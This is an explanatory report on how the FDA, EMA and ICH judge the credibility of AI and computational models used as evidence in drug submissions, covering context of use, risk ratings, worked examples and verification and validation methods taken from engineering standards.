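# How drug regulators judge the credibility of AI-generated evidence in submissions

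## What regulators are asked to trust, and which rules apply

A drug regulator is a public authority that decides whether a medicine may enter human trials and, later, whether a company may sell it. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does the scientific assessment of most new medicines. The company or other body that develops the drug, called the sponsor, runs the experiments and sends the results to the regulator as a submission. One drug goes through many submissions. An American sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND) before giving an unapproved drug to people, a new drug application (NDA) to sell it, and supplements when it later changes the label or the factory. An NDA covers animal toxicity studies, clinical trials and the chemistry of the finished product. Reviewers use it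 to judge whether the drug is safe, effective and well made, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

Some of the evidence in these files now comes from artificial intelligence (AI) models. A model can use a patient's weight, age and kidney function to estimate how much of a dose will reach the blood, and the sponsor uses that estimate to choose a dose for children. A model can help select trial patients by identifying, from medical records, people whose disease will probably worsen within a year, so that a smaller trial can still give a clear answer. In a trial of a liver drug, it can grade the scar tissue on each biopsy slide as a pathologist would, and those grades may decide whether the trial succeeded. AI can also inspect products in the factory. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the draft guidance at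 the centre of this subject, includes a worked example in which a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug and flags the ones that deviate.

The FDA's list of uses is longer and includes cutting the number of animal studies, sorting reports of side effects once a drug is on sale, choosing manufacturing conditions, and combining data from trials, patient registries, genetic databases and social media to understand a disease better. Most of these models use machine learning, in which an algorithm gets better at a task by training on data, but the FDA wrote the draft for AI models in general.

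The best figures on how often submissions include AI come from FDA officials speaking at conferences, and they are not fully consistent. The agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) had one application with AI components in 2016. Hao Zhu, who directs its pharmacometrics division, counted three submissions in 2018 and 170 in 2022, according to *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components* (Eglovitch, 2023), a report for the news service of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* gives CDER's total for 2016 to 2023 as over 500 submissions. In October 2025 Gabriel Innes, an assistant director for data science and AI policy at the FDA, gave a total of more than 1,000 since 2016 and counted 248 investigational new drug applications (INDs) in 2024 alone (Eglovitch, *FDA officials*,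 2025).

Two months later Tala Fakhouri, who had moved from data science policy at CDER to the research company Parexel, put the number at only "over 800", according to Eglovitch's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (2025). She may have been using an older tally. In June 2026 an FDA official again cited more than 1,000, this time for the drug and biologics centres together, in RAPS's *DIA*. The number clearly grew up to 2022, but the pace since then is unclear because the later figures are round minimums and do not all cover the same centres. Cancer drugs account for the largest share. A bare count also combines uses that differ greatly for a reviewer, such as a model that trimmed a list of trial candidates and one whose output decided whether a trial had worked.

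### Credibility belongs to a use

In each of these cases, the reviewer needs a reason to believe the model's output. The FDA defines credibility as trust, established through evidence the sponsor collects, in how an AI model performs in a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's exact role and scope in answering the question at hand, including what other evidence is used alongside it. Under this definition, a model can be credible only for a particular use.

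A sponsor might use the biopsy reader to sort slides so that pathologists look at the doubtful ones first. It might also use the same software, with the same weights (the internal numbers that training sets), to produce the grades that decide the trial, with no pathologist involved. The second use should require stronger proof, because a sorting mistake takes up some of a pathologist's time, while grading mistakes can put a useless drug on the market or keep a good one off it. Evidence from one group of patients also doesn't automatically apply to another. Testing the reader on adults with advanced scarring tells a sponsor little about how it performs on children with early disease. A high score on a public benchmark or a clean record in an earlier drug programme is therefore not enough to show that the reader is reliable for a new use.

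Sponsors were sending regulators statistical models long before machine learning, but the FDA gives four reasons in the draft why AI needs its own guidance.

One concern is the training data, which vary in quality, size and how well they represent the patients or manufacturing process in question. A model trained on unbalanced data may be biased in ways that its average score doesn't show. The FDA wants the data to be relevant, meaning they contain the key items and enough representative people, and reliable, meaning they are accurate, complete and traceable.

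Opacity is another problem. The computation is complex enough that outsiders may struggle to understand how the developers built the model or how it gets from input to answer. The FDA asks for methodological transparency, which means including a detailed account of the methods and processes behind the model in the submission. Even with that account, a reviewer may still not know why the model put a particular patient in the low-risk group.

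Another difficulty is uncertainty about a model's accuracy in use, which the FDA warns may be hard to interpret, explain or quantify. A laboratory balance has a known margin of error, but a model that is right 95 times in 100 on its test set may be right far less often for unusual patients, and its output may not show this.

The last reason is data drift. A model's performance can change over time, or between hospitals or factories, when the incoming data differ from its training data. If the vial manufacturer switches to a slightly darker glass, the camera images change and the model may start to misjudge fill levels, even though the software hasn't changed. The FDA concludes that such models need maintenance for as long as they are in use.

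All of these problems existed in some form before AI. A dosing equation, for example, can also be based on a poor sample. But the problems are harder to spot in a model with millions of parameters than in one with six.

### The rules, in order of date

The five most important documents give advice, of varying authority, on how to satisfy the binding rules when part of the evidence comes from a model. None of the five is law. In the United States, the binding rules are the federal drug statute and the regulations on clinical trials, the protection of trial participants and good manufacturing practice. These rules apply whether or not a sponsor uses AI.

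The oldest is V&V 40, an engineering standard for computer simulations of medical devices. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) released it in November 2018, according to ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation*. "V&V" stands for verification, which checks that the code does what the model specifies, and validation, which checks the model's predictions against reality. According to the abstract of ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), the standard's main idea is that the credibility a model needs should match how far a decision relies on it and the consequences if the decision is wrong. The standard is voluntary, but the FDA has formally recognised it for devices, which gives it more weight than an ordinary professional text.

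In November 2023 the FDA issued final guidance on the credibility of computational modelling in device submissions. Like all FDA guidance, it contains only recommendations. It matters for drugs mainly because the FDA refers drug sponsors to it when they rate how bad a wrong decision would be.

The January 2025 draft applied this approach to AI in drug development. The FDA acknowledges that it took the main concepts from V&V 40, although ASME had developed that standard for physics-based models of devices. The agency built a seven-step process around those concepts, from framing the question to deciding whether the model is adequate. It also drew on an expert workshop in December 2022, more than 800 outside comments on earlier discussion papers, and the submissions it had already seen.

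The FDA's draft guidance has little legal force. Even final guidance doesn't bind the FDA or the public. The word "should" in it means a suggestion, and a sponsor may take another approach if that approach meets the statutes and regulations. This guidance is also still a draft, which the FDA circulated for comment under the label "Not for Implementation". A sponsor can ignore it without breaking any rule, but must then persuade the same reviewers with some other argument, which is probably why companies pay attention to it.

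The FDA had not published a final version of the draft by early December 2026, and its list of new guidance, with entries up to 20 October, does not include one. In June, Anindita Saha of the FDA's device centre said that the agency was working on the final version and reviewing more than 1,400 comments, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *DIA*. Changes in the agency's leadership may have contributed to the delay. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, Marty Makary, who had pushed for AI across the agency, has stepped down, and that the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have also left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as CDER's contact for the draft, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led and governed the agency-wide work. Searches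 for a final text may need to include "super intelligence", which the agency has used instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents since 16 November 2026, under a presidential order. The FDA (2026) explains that this change leaves existing guidance in effect as written and puts no new duty on sponsors.

Meanwhile the FDA and the EMA had agreed on something shorter. On 14 January 2026, after what the FDA (2026) described as several months of collaboration, the two agencies released ten principles. In condensed form, from the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), they are:

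1. Human-centric by design: development and use follow ethical and human-centred values.
2. Risk-based approach: validation, safeguards and oversight are in proportion to the context of use and the model's risk.
3. Adherence to standards, whether legal, ethical, technical, scientific, regulatory or on cybersecurity, including the established good-practice rules of the drug industry.
4. Clear context of use: a well-defined role and scope for the technology.
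5. Multidisciplinary expertise, covering both the AI and the setting in which people use it, throughout its life.
6. Data governance and documentation: a traceable, verifiable record of where the data came from, how the developers processed them and what analytical choices they made, with protection for sensitive data.
7. Model design and development practices: sound software engineering and data fit for the use, with attention to interpretability, explainability and predictive performance.
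8. Risk-based performance assessment of the complete system, including the way people and the AI interact.
9. Life cycle management: scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation, for instance to catch drift.
10. Clear, essential information: plain language for users and patients about the technology's use, performance, limits, data and updates.

Sponsors are unlikely to object to any of these, and reviewers are unlikely to reject a model because of one alone, since none comes with a test or a threshold. The EMA presents them as a foundation for good practice and as a guide to where regulators and standards bodies could work together on something more detailed. Their practical value for now is that both agencies have agreed to use the same vocabulary. A company that files with both can define one context of use and expect both sets of reviewers to know what it means.

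The fifth document, guideline M15 from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), has the widest reach. Regulators and industry associations write common technical guidelines through ICH, and the regulators then adopt them at home. M15 covers model-informed drug development, the use of modelling and simulation to generate evidence for decisions about a drug. ICH adopted it on 29 January 2026, according to ICH's *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). The EMA's committee for human medicines had approved it six days earlier, and it came into effect in the EU on 23 July, according to the agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). The FDA issued it as final guidance at the start of June. In the notice for its *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), the FDA says the guideline provides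 recommendations on planning, evaluating and documenting evidence from modelling and simulation, along with a shared assessment framework and shared terms.

Like other FDA guidance, M15 is not binding in the United States, and in Europe a sponsor may depart from a guideline if it can justify doing so. But M15 is the only detailed guidance of the five that is both final and about drugs. For some AI models it overlaps with the FDA's draft, which includes predictive modelling of drug levels among its examples. A sponsor with such a model has good reason to read both.

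### What the FDA draft leaves out

The FDA's draft guidance covers only AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft excludes two large areas of AI use.

Drug discovery is the first of them. pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* explains that discovery comes well before any regulatory decision. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows why a regulator can leave discovery out. The company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026), reports that in September 2026 the first patient received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large late-stage test that normally precedes an application for approval. The FDA never has to decide whether to believe the discovery model, because trials must still show that the drug is safe and effective,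 whatever the software got right or wrong when it proposed the molecule. If the drug fails, the company loses its money and the regulator has nothing to approve.

The exemption depends on how the software is used, though. A sponsor that runs a toxicity model to choose among candidate molecules is doing discovery, which is exempt. If it later submits the same model's predictions in place of an animal study, it is producing evidence of safety, and the draft applies.

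The FDA also leaves out AI that a company uses for operational efficiency, such as managing internal workflows, allocating resources or drafting a submission. This exemption has a condition. The use must not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Software that polishes the wording of a trial report presumably meets the condition, and software that works out the numbers in the report does not. (AI agents that run an analysis and also write it up make this line harder to draw.)

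Many uses of AI are less clear-cut. According to Eglovitch, Fakhouri pointed to running clinical trials and to manufacturing, where a company may use AI without describing it in a submission but FDA inspectors can still ask about it when they visit. The draft covers some of these uses, because the FDA counts the steps companies take to comply with its rules, including good manufacturing practice, as regulatory decisions. It also notes that companies usually keep their procedures for monitoring side effects on file and show them on request. Fakhouri still thought industry needed more guidance in this area.

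CDER's 2026 agenda includes guidance on AI and machine learning in pharmaceutical manufacturing (Eglovitch, *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*, 2026). In July the centre added a supplement on software assurance, which means showing that software is fit for its purpose, for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, 2026). CDER is not obliged to follow its agenda. For now, the FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure whether the draft covers their use of AI to contact the agency early.

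## Framing the question and rating the model's risk

For a model covered by the FDA's draft guidance, the sponsor's first three steps are to state the question the model will help answer, describe the model's part in the answer, and rate the risk of relying on it. Testing comes later, and the rating determines how much is needed. For some low-risk models, the FDA may want only minimal information about the model, its data and its training. For high-risk models, it may want all the information on its list and more, along with stricter performance targets.

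The agency illustrates these steps with two invented products, Drug A and Drug B. It stops the examples at step 3 because the right tests depend on details of a drug programme that invented products lack.

### The question and the context of use

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in the clinic for 24 hours of monitoring after dosing, but the results showed that some were at low risk. For a new trial, the sponsor proposes to identify low-risk participants with an AI model, send them home after dosing, and monitor them as outpatients.

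Step 1 is to define the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. For Drug A, the question is which participants count as low risk and don't need to stay in the clinic. AI is not part of the question, and a sponsor could also answer it with a blood test or a doctor's assessment. Such evidence can be used alongside a model's output.

A camera system checks vials of Drug B, an injectable medicine. The drug's fill volume is a critical quality attribute, meaning it must be within set limits before the manufacturer can release the product. Here the FDA words the question as "Do vials of Drug B meet established fill volume specifications?"

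In step 2, the sponsor describes the context of use in detail. The role of Drug A's model is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups using their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. The model's scope is wide because its output alone determines whether a participant stays or goes home.

Drug B's camera has a similar role, since its software judges from images whether a vial's volume has deviated. But the camera is not the only basis for releasing a batch, because the manufacturer also independently measures the fill volume of a representative sample of vials.

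The other evidence can come from laboratory tests, animal studies, clinical trials or studies that validate a manufacturing process. Sponsors should list it at this stage because the next step depends on it.

### Two ratings combined into one

Step 3 is to rate the model's risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer to the question were wrong. The FDA shows the two as the axes of a matrix in which risk rises from low to high as either increases, and it wants sponsors to rate each independently of the other.

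The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and then to harm, not as a risk intrinsic to the model. A sponsor therefore can't lower the rating by arguing that the model is accurate. Later tests must establish accuracy, and the rating determines how hard the sponsor must work to establish it.

For Drug A, influence is high because the model alone determines the type of monitoring. Consequence is high because a participant who needed to stay in the clinic could have a life-threatening reaction at home, where proper treatment may not be available. The model risk is therefore high.

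The FDA rates the combined risk for Drug B differently, as medium. It rates the consequence as high because a vial with the wrong volume can lead to medication errors. A nurse may be unable to draw the labelled amount from it, or may pool the contents of several vials to make up one dose. But the camera's influence is low because the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch.

The sampling keeps Drug B out of the top risk category. If the manufacturer stopped sampling and released vials on the camera's output alone, the model's influence would rise to high and so would the risk, with no change to the software. Drug A's sponsor could lower its model's influence and risk by adding a second, independent indicator of who is likely to have the reaction. Neither company can change the consequence rating this way, because the FDA defines consequence by the overall decision, whatever part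 the model plays in it.

For the consequence rating, the FDA recommends considering how severe the harm could be and how probable it is, and notes that some risk tools also consider how easily someone would detect it. It gives no formula for combining these factors, so comparing a rare but fatal outcome with a common but mild one requires considerable judgement.

### The same cases under ICH M15

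M15 has the same core elements under slightly different names and sets them out in a standard assessment table. The sponsor fills in one table for each question of interest. In the EMA's published version of M15, the table opens with six key elements: the question, the context of use, model influence, consequence of wrong decision, model risk and model impact. The sponsor rates the last four as low, medium or high and must justify each rating. At the planning stage, the sponsor adds the technical criteria the model must meet and explains why modelling suits the question. When it submits the evidence, it adds the results and its conclusion on whether they are good enough to use.

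Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development*, notes that the final guideline adds instructions for rating influence and consequence that were not in ICH's earlier draft. Influence should generally be rated high when the model is the only support for a decision, and may be rated low or medium when there is considerable evidence from elsewhere. The consequence rating should reflect how severe the possible harm is and how likely a wrong decision is to cause it.

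Trial statisticians have traditionally concentrated on the type-1 error, which in a drug trial usually means concluding that a useless drug works. Slides from a working group of EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, describe M15 as widening that focus to the consequence and probability of any wrong decision (*Credibility of Assumptions & Modelling*, 2026).

Model impact measures how far the sponsor's approach departs from the regulatory standard for answering the question or, where no standard exists, from what regulators would expect. The FDA's draft has no equivalent. Model impact is easy to confuse with influence, and when ICH consulted on the draft of M15, Parexel and the consultancy Pharmetheus both asked for a clearer distinction, according to RAPS (2025).

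An illustrative table in Marshall's *Model qualification and relief from regulatory review*, a presentation for an EMA panel discussion, shows the difference between influence and impact. In all of its cases a model provides the primary evidence, so influence is always high. Impact is high if no regulator has qualified the model, meaning formally accepted it for a stated use. Impact is low if the sponsor uses a qualified model within its scope, because using that model is then the regulatory standard. Marshall based the table on the draft guideline and noted that it did not represent a consensus of the ICH group.

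ICH has since published its own worked case, *Example of Assessment Table* (2026), about an intravenous drug for a chronic disease. The drug is approved for adults at 4 mg per kilogram of body weight every four weeks. The sponsor wants to add a fixed dose to the label, which would be simpler to give and might prevent calculation errors. With a fixed dose, however, lighter patients get more drug per kilogram. At 300 mg, for example, a 100 kg patient would get 3 mg per kilogram and a 50 kg patient would get 6. The sponsor uses a model of how drug levels vary between patients to simulate both ways of dosing across the full range of body weights, then compares the results with the levels that proved effective and acceptably safe in Phase 3.

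The sponsor rates influence as medium because the simulations and the existing clinical trials both contribute significantly to the answer. It rates consequence separately for efficacy and safety. The efficacy rating is low because 95% of Phase 2 patients stayed within the target range even at half the Phase 3 exposure, so a moderate underdose should do little harm. The safety rating is medium. Exposures up to twice the Phase 3 level had caused no serious side effects, but there were few data at the highest levels, and a rare serious effect remained possible. The overall consequence is therefore medium too.

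Model risk is therefore medium. Model impact is high because regulators would normally expect a clinical study before a new dosing regimen goes on the label. The risk rating determines how thoroughly the sponsor must evaluate the model. A high impact rating makes clear to both sides that the sponsor wants to replace evidence regulators are used to seeing, and the sponsor has to explain why the substitute is good enough. In this example, the sponsor argues that, if the model passes its technical criteria, matching drug levels may be as robust as a dedicated study comparing the two regimens. ICH warns that the ratings only illustrate one scenario and don't represent any regulator's position.

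The same table can cover Drug A and Drug B. Neither the FDA nor ICH has rated them under M15, so their M15 entries below come from applying the guideline's wording. Drug B's entries are also hypothetical, because a factory camera doesn't clearly fall within a guideline on model-informed drug development.

| Case | Influence | Consequence | Risk (FDA) | Risk (M15) | Impact (M15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
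| Drug A: who may go home | High | High | High | High | Probably high |
| Drug B: vial fill | Low | High | Medium | Medium or high | Probably low |
| ICH's fixed dose | Medium | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |

The model for Drug A is clearly high risk because it is the sole source of support and a mistake could kill someone. Its impact is probably high too, because sending people home based on a model's output departs from the earlier trials, which required everyone to stay for 24 hours.

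Drug B shows where the documents can diverge. Under M15, when the ratings for influence and consequence differ, the more influential one may determine the overall rating, and the sponsor should explain this in its justification. If consequence determines it, Drug B is high risk. Medium remains possible if the sponsor can argue that the sampling deserves more weight, since ICH wrote "may". ICH doesn't explain how to tell which rating is more influential, and its worked case doesn't help because both ratings are medium. A company could rate the same camera as medium risk for one purpose and high for another without any change in the facts, and the high rating would bring a heavier evaluation. The model impact is probably low either way, because the camera supplements an accepted release test rather than replacing it.

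### The EMA's two terms

Before M15 was final, the EMA had set out different terms in its *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a statement of the agency's current thinking. "High patient risk" refers to systems that affect patient safety, and "high regulatory impact" refers to cases where the effect on regulatory decisions is substantial.

The draft had used the plainer phrase "high risk". The agency replaced it, RAPS reports, because the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own definition of high-risk AI. The change also partly addressed a complaint about the draft. In its *Response public consultation EMA AI reflection paper* (2023), the campaign group Health Action International asked the EMA to say which risks it meant, such as risks to patient safety, scientific rigour or access to treatment, and to give concrete indicators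 of a high-risk use. The final terms distinguish harm to patients from influence on regulators, but they don't mention access to treatment, and the agency defines them in a sentence, without indicators or thresholds.

In the paper's examples, data analysis in an early trial is often low risk, but assigning treatments or choosing doses can carry high patient risk. A model that helps measure the primary endpoint of a late-stage trial, the main result by which the trial succeeds or fails, has high regulatory impact. A model that helps doctors decide who should receive an approved medicine, or at what dose, has both high patient risk and high regulatory impact. In drug discovery, the regulatory impact can be low if poor performance hurts only the developer.

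The EMA doesn't combine the two labels into a single score as the FDA does, and either one is enough to trigger closer scrutiny. If a model in a clinical trial has high patient risk or high regulatory impact, and the EMA hasn't already qualified the method for that use, assessors may ask for the full model architecture, the development and testing logs, the training data and a description of the data processing.

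The Drug A model would clearly count as high patient risk. Its regulatory impact is harder to judge, since it guides care during the trial and doesn't measure whether the drug works. But it could still affect the evidence, because if staff notice fewer mild side effects in people who are at home, the drug will look safer than it is. For Drug B, the EMA gives no label and refers manufacturers to existing principles of quality risk management. High patient risk seems a reasonable label, since a misfilled vial can harm a patient.

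The agencies also disagree about what goes into the rating. For the EMA, risk depends on the AI technology and the quality of the data as well as on the context of use and the technology's influence. Suppose two sponsors want to use a model for the same purpose, but one has excellent training data and the other has patchy records. Under the FDA's definition, both models have the same risk and should face the same standard of proof, which the second sponsor will find harder to meet. Under the EMA's definition, the second sponsor's risk is higher from the start. This probably has little effect on the work either sponsor has to do, but it can affect the form they fill in.

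A sponsor filing in Europe also has to distinguish two meanings of "impact". Regulatory impact is closer to what the FDA and ICH call influence, weighted by the importance of the decision, while model impact in M15 is about novelty. A qualified model that supplies the main evidence for a drug's benefit would have high regulatory impact and low model impact.

### How ratings go wrong

The wording of the question can distort the rest of the assessment. Suppose Drug A's sponsor asked how likely each participant is to have the reaction. The consequence of a wrong answer might look mild, because a wrong percentage harms no one until someone acts on it. The FDA's version of the question includes the action, letting a person leave the clinic, so the danger is clear.

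M15 allows the same approach, since the question can be broader than the model's intended use. In ICH's fixed-dose case, the model predicts only drug levels, but the question is whether the new regimen would be about as effective and safe as the old one. But a question can be too broad. If Drug A's sponsor asked whether the drug is safe, the model would be a small part of the evidence compared with years of trial data, and its influence would seem low even though it alone determined which patients went home.

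Influence is also easy to understate, because a sponsor can list other evidence that does little to support the decision. Drug B's batch sample could be such evidence. The FDA doesn't say how many vials the manufacturer measures or how often the filling line goes wrong. Suppose one vial in 200 is underfilled and staff measure 20 vials from each batch. The chance that the sample contains at least one underfilled vial is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%, so the sample would contain no underfilled vials in roughly nine batches out of ten.

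The same 20 vials would almost certainly expose a pump that underfilled the whole batch. The sample is strong evidence about faults that affect every vial but weak evidence about scattered ones, for which the camera is almost the only check. A low influence rating is therefore reasonable for batch-wide faults but doubtful for scattered ones. If the manufacturer released batches on sampling alone before it had the camera, it could reply that a fault the camera misses leaves patients no worse off than before. That is fair as long as the company doesn't relax its other checks because of the camera.

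Human review can also add hardly any evidence, as when a doctor signs off on Drug A's low-risk list after seeing only the model's output. Review would reduce the model's influence only if the doctor had other information and a real chance of overruling the list.

A subtler mistake is to consider the model's role when rating consequence. Drug B's manufacturer might argue that a camera error would do little harm because the sampling would catch it, and rate the consequence as low. But the sampling has already lowered the influence rating to low, and counting the same safeguard again would lower the model risk from medium to low. The FDA rules this out in a footnote, which says that sponsors should consider the question of interest when they rate consequence, but not the model's context of use.

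CMAC's *Stage 3*, a guide from a British centre for research on medicines manufacturing, does not keep to that distinction. It gives the second factor in model risk as "Decision consequence if the model were incorrect". This is close to the wording of M15 and the ASME standard, both of which it cites, but they refer to the consequence of a wrong decision rather than a wrong model. A reader could easily conclude from the guide's wording that the rating may take into account the safeguards between a model error and a patient.

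M15 makes clearer than the FDA's draft that the relevant probability is that of harm once a wrong decision has been made. For Drug A, that means the chance that someone who should have stayed in the clinic comes to harm at home. The sponsor might make a similar mistake by arguing that harm is improbable because the model is rarely wrong, but how often the model sends the wrong person home should be assessed in the tests.

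### Sponsors rate themselves

This process gives the sponsor a conflict of interest. The sponsor writes the question, lists the supporting evidence and proposes the ratings, but it also has less work to do if the rating is lower, and commercial reasons to want that. Neither the FDA nor ICH has set numerical boundaries between low, medium and high, so the categories do little to prevent a rating that is too low. Even two honest teams could disagree over Drug B. The FDA acknowledges that rating the risk takes expertise and judgement, and says that this judgement involves the agency as well as sponsors.

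Part of the answer is that M15 requires a justification for every rating, which the EMA's text of the guideline calls essential to the assessment. A reviewer can do little with the word "low" on its own. If the manufacturer has to write that influence is low because staff measure 20 vials from each batch, the reviewer can do the arithmetic above and object. Requiring reasons doesn't stop a sponsor from choosing a convenient rating, but it makes a bad one easier to find.

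The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the risk rating and their planned tests with it before they begin testing. The plan they bring should include at least the question, the context of use, the model risk and the proposed tests. Drug A's sponsor could raise its model at a formal meeting before applying to start the trial, and Drug B's manufacturer could go to the FDA's programme for emerging manufacturing technology. The EMA likewise advises early contact whenever an AI system might affect the balance between a medicine's benefits and risks. Settling the rating early is also in the sponsor's interest. A disagreement at this stage means some redrafting, but if it comes up only after submission, the sponsor may have to repeat the tests to a higher standard or find other evidence.

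This is a reasonable answer for a sponsor that wants approval and expects close review, but early discussion remains voluntary. In ICH's fixed-dose case, the sponsor does not discuss its modelling strategy with regulators before submitting the finished table, so they first see its medium risk rating with the results. ICH presumably chose that situation for simplicity, but the guideline allows it.

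The check is weakest for AI that a company uses to monitor side effects once a drug is on sale. The FDA recognises that some of these uses have no established meeting for discussing them. It runs a programme on AI in drug safety monitoring, but companies can't use it to get advice on complying with the rules. They may complete all seven steps on their own, and the first outsider to read the risk rating may then be an FDA inspector, when the model is already in use.

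## Testing methods inherited from engineering models

A model's risk rating determines how thorough a sponsor's tests should be, but not what they should cover. Engineers had already addressed that question in ASME's V&V 40 standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices, such as models of blood flowing through a pump or a metal implant bending under load. The 2018 edition is still current, though ASME (2026) now lists it as VVUQ 40, adding "UQ" for uncertainty quantification.

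### From the equations to the patient

The tests run in a fixed order because each relies on the one before. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) describes the sequence.

Code verification checks software for bugs. A flow simulation, for example, divides the fluid into many small cells and solves the equations of motion approximately in each. A few simple problems, such as steady flow through a straight pipe, have exact solutions, so engineers can run the software on one and measure its error. In the strictest version of the test, they repeat the run with smaller and smaller cells. If theory predicts that halving the cell size will cut the error to a quarter, but the error only halves, the code probably has a mistake.

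Calculation verification estimates the numerical error in the problem the engineers want to solve. Because that problem has no known exact answer, they use smaller cells and time steps and see how much the result changes. They also check for rounding errors, a solver that stops too early and user mistakes. They have to do all this before comparing the model with reality, because a numerical error can cancel out a flaw in the physics and make a bad model look accurate.

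Engineers validate a simulation by comparing its predictions with measurements from a comparator, usually a laboratory experiment whose inputs and outputs match the simulation's as closely as possible. They calculate the gap between the two and also have to estimate how uncertain that gap is.

Uncertainty quantification provides this estimate. The uncertainty comes from the model's assumptions, its numerical solution, inputs that nobody knows exactly, and the experiment itself. One common method is to run the model many times, drawing inputs such as the flow rate and the fluid's viscosity at random from their plausible ranges, and measure the spread of the results. Viceconti and colleagues would still distrust a model that matched the experiment if there was great uncertainty about its form.

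How closely a simulation must match an experiment depends on the decision it informs. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* proposes comparing the model's error with the distance between its prediction and the point at which harm begins. Suppose red blood cells start to break at a stress of 200 units. If the simulation predicts 100 and the experiment gives 110, both are well below that threshold, so the error doesn't matter. If the simulation predicts 195, the same error could change the answer, because the actual stress could be 205. The paper also says that the permitted error should depend on model risk, and that deciding whether a model is validated well enough is often subjective.

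The last activity is to assess applicability, or how relevant the validation evidence is to the context of use. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone will remodel around a hip implant. Engineers may validate it by measuring strain on a synthetic bone under a few controlled loads, and then use it for patients with bones of varying stiffness who walk, climb stairs and stumble. The closer the tests are to those conditions, the more confidence they give. But this assessment does not test whether the stated use is correct. If the engineers have underestimated how many steps a patient takes in a year, they can follow the standard completely and still reach the wrong conclusion about the implant.

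V&V 40 breaks these activities down into credibility factors, and for each factor the modeller writes a list of increasingly rigorous options. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), a presentation for the FDA, gives three options for the number of samples in a validation experiment: one, several but too few for statistics, or a statistically meaningful number. A medium-risk model would normally justify the middle option. Most lists have three options, though, and many risk scales have five levels, so a rating can fall between options. In the FDA's webinar on its device-modelling guidance (2024), Pathmanathan advised choosing the more rigorous option by default, but allowed that a company could argue for another. His colleague Brent Craven said that even V&V 40 has no way of calculating a final credibility score,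 so the case depends on a written justification.

### One pump, two uses

A blood pump shows how a riskier use raises the demands on the same model. Shear stress is the force of fluid layers sliding past one another, and red cells experience far more of it in pumps than in the body. *From Early Models to Emerging Trends* (Guidetti, Costantino and De Gaetano, 2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 15 pascals in the body and up to 200 in devices such as pumps. Red cells that rupture, a process called haemolysis, leak haemoglobin into the plasma.

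The FDA developed a simple centrifugal pump and a nozzle as benchmarks for simulations of damage to red blood cells. Malinauskas (2017) reports that several laboratories measured how the two devices behaved, and that more than 20 independent groups tried to simulate them. The FDA (2026) offers the red-cell measurements to modellers for early checks, before they assess the credibility of a model for their own device.

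In *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps*, Goodin and Taskin (2026) describe a worked case built on the benchmark pump, which Goodin published with Morrison, Hariharan and others in 2019. The pump is real, but the haemolysis results are hypothetical. The question is whether the pump's damage to red cells is acceptable for each of two intended uses.

In one example, a blood pump supports a patient during heart surgery, which takes hours. Engineers use a simulation to find the two combinations of flow and pump speed likely to cause the most haemolysis (damage to red blood cells), then measure the damage at those settings in laboratory tests with blood. If the simulation is wrong, they may test the wrong settings, but they still have direct measurements of haemolysis.

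In the other use, surgeons implant the pump to assist a failing heart. The pump must run at flows of 2 to 6 litres a minute and speeds of 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions a minute. The engineers have measurements at three settings: the two suspected worst cases and one at low flow. At two further extremes they have only the simulation, so the simulation's influence on the decision is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a patient whose pump destroys too many red cells may need more surgery or a replacement pump. The model risk is 5 on the case's scale of 1 to 5.

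The simulation works out the flow from physics, but it estimates the damage with a formula that researchers have fitted to experiments:

D = A × τ^β × t^α

D is the fraction of haemoglobin that leaks out, τ is the shear stress and t is the time a cell spends under it. A, β and α are fitted constants whose values have differed between experiments.

Because the risk was 5, the team had to be thorough at every stage. It checked the damage formula against published benchmarks and calculated how much error the mesh's cell size introduced into the blood speed and haemolysis results. For validation, it tracked particles in a blood-like fluid to map the flow, and measured damage in pig or human blood. It repeated both experiments five times at every setting. It also tested a clinically approved pump for comparison and used that pump's haemolysis to set the acceptable limit, which it called 1.

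At the first setting, the damage stayed acceptable even after the team allowed for uncertainty. At the second and third, the values could have been above 1 because of uncertainty in both the measurements and the simulation. The fourth and fifth settings had no measurements. The team judged the damage at the fourth acceptable by assuming that the errors would be similar to those at the first, but found the uncertainty at the fifth too great to make that judgment. The simulation was therefore not credible across the pump's whole range. Goodin and Taskin suggest filling the gap with animal tests or a direct comparison with a pump already on the market.

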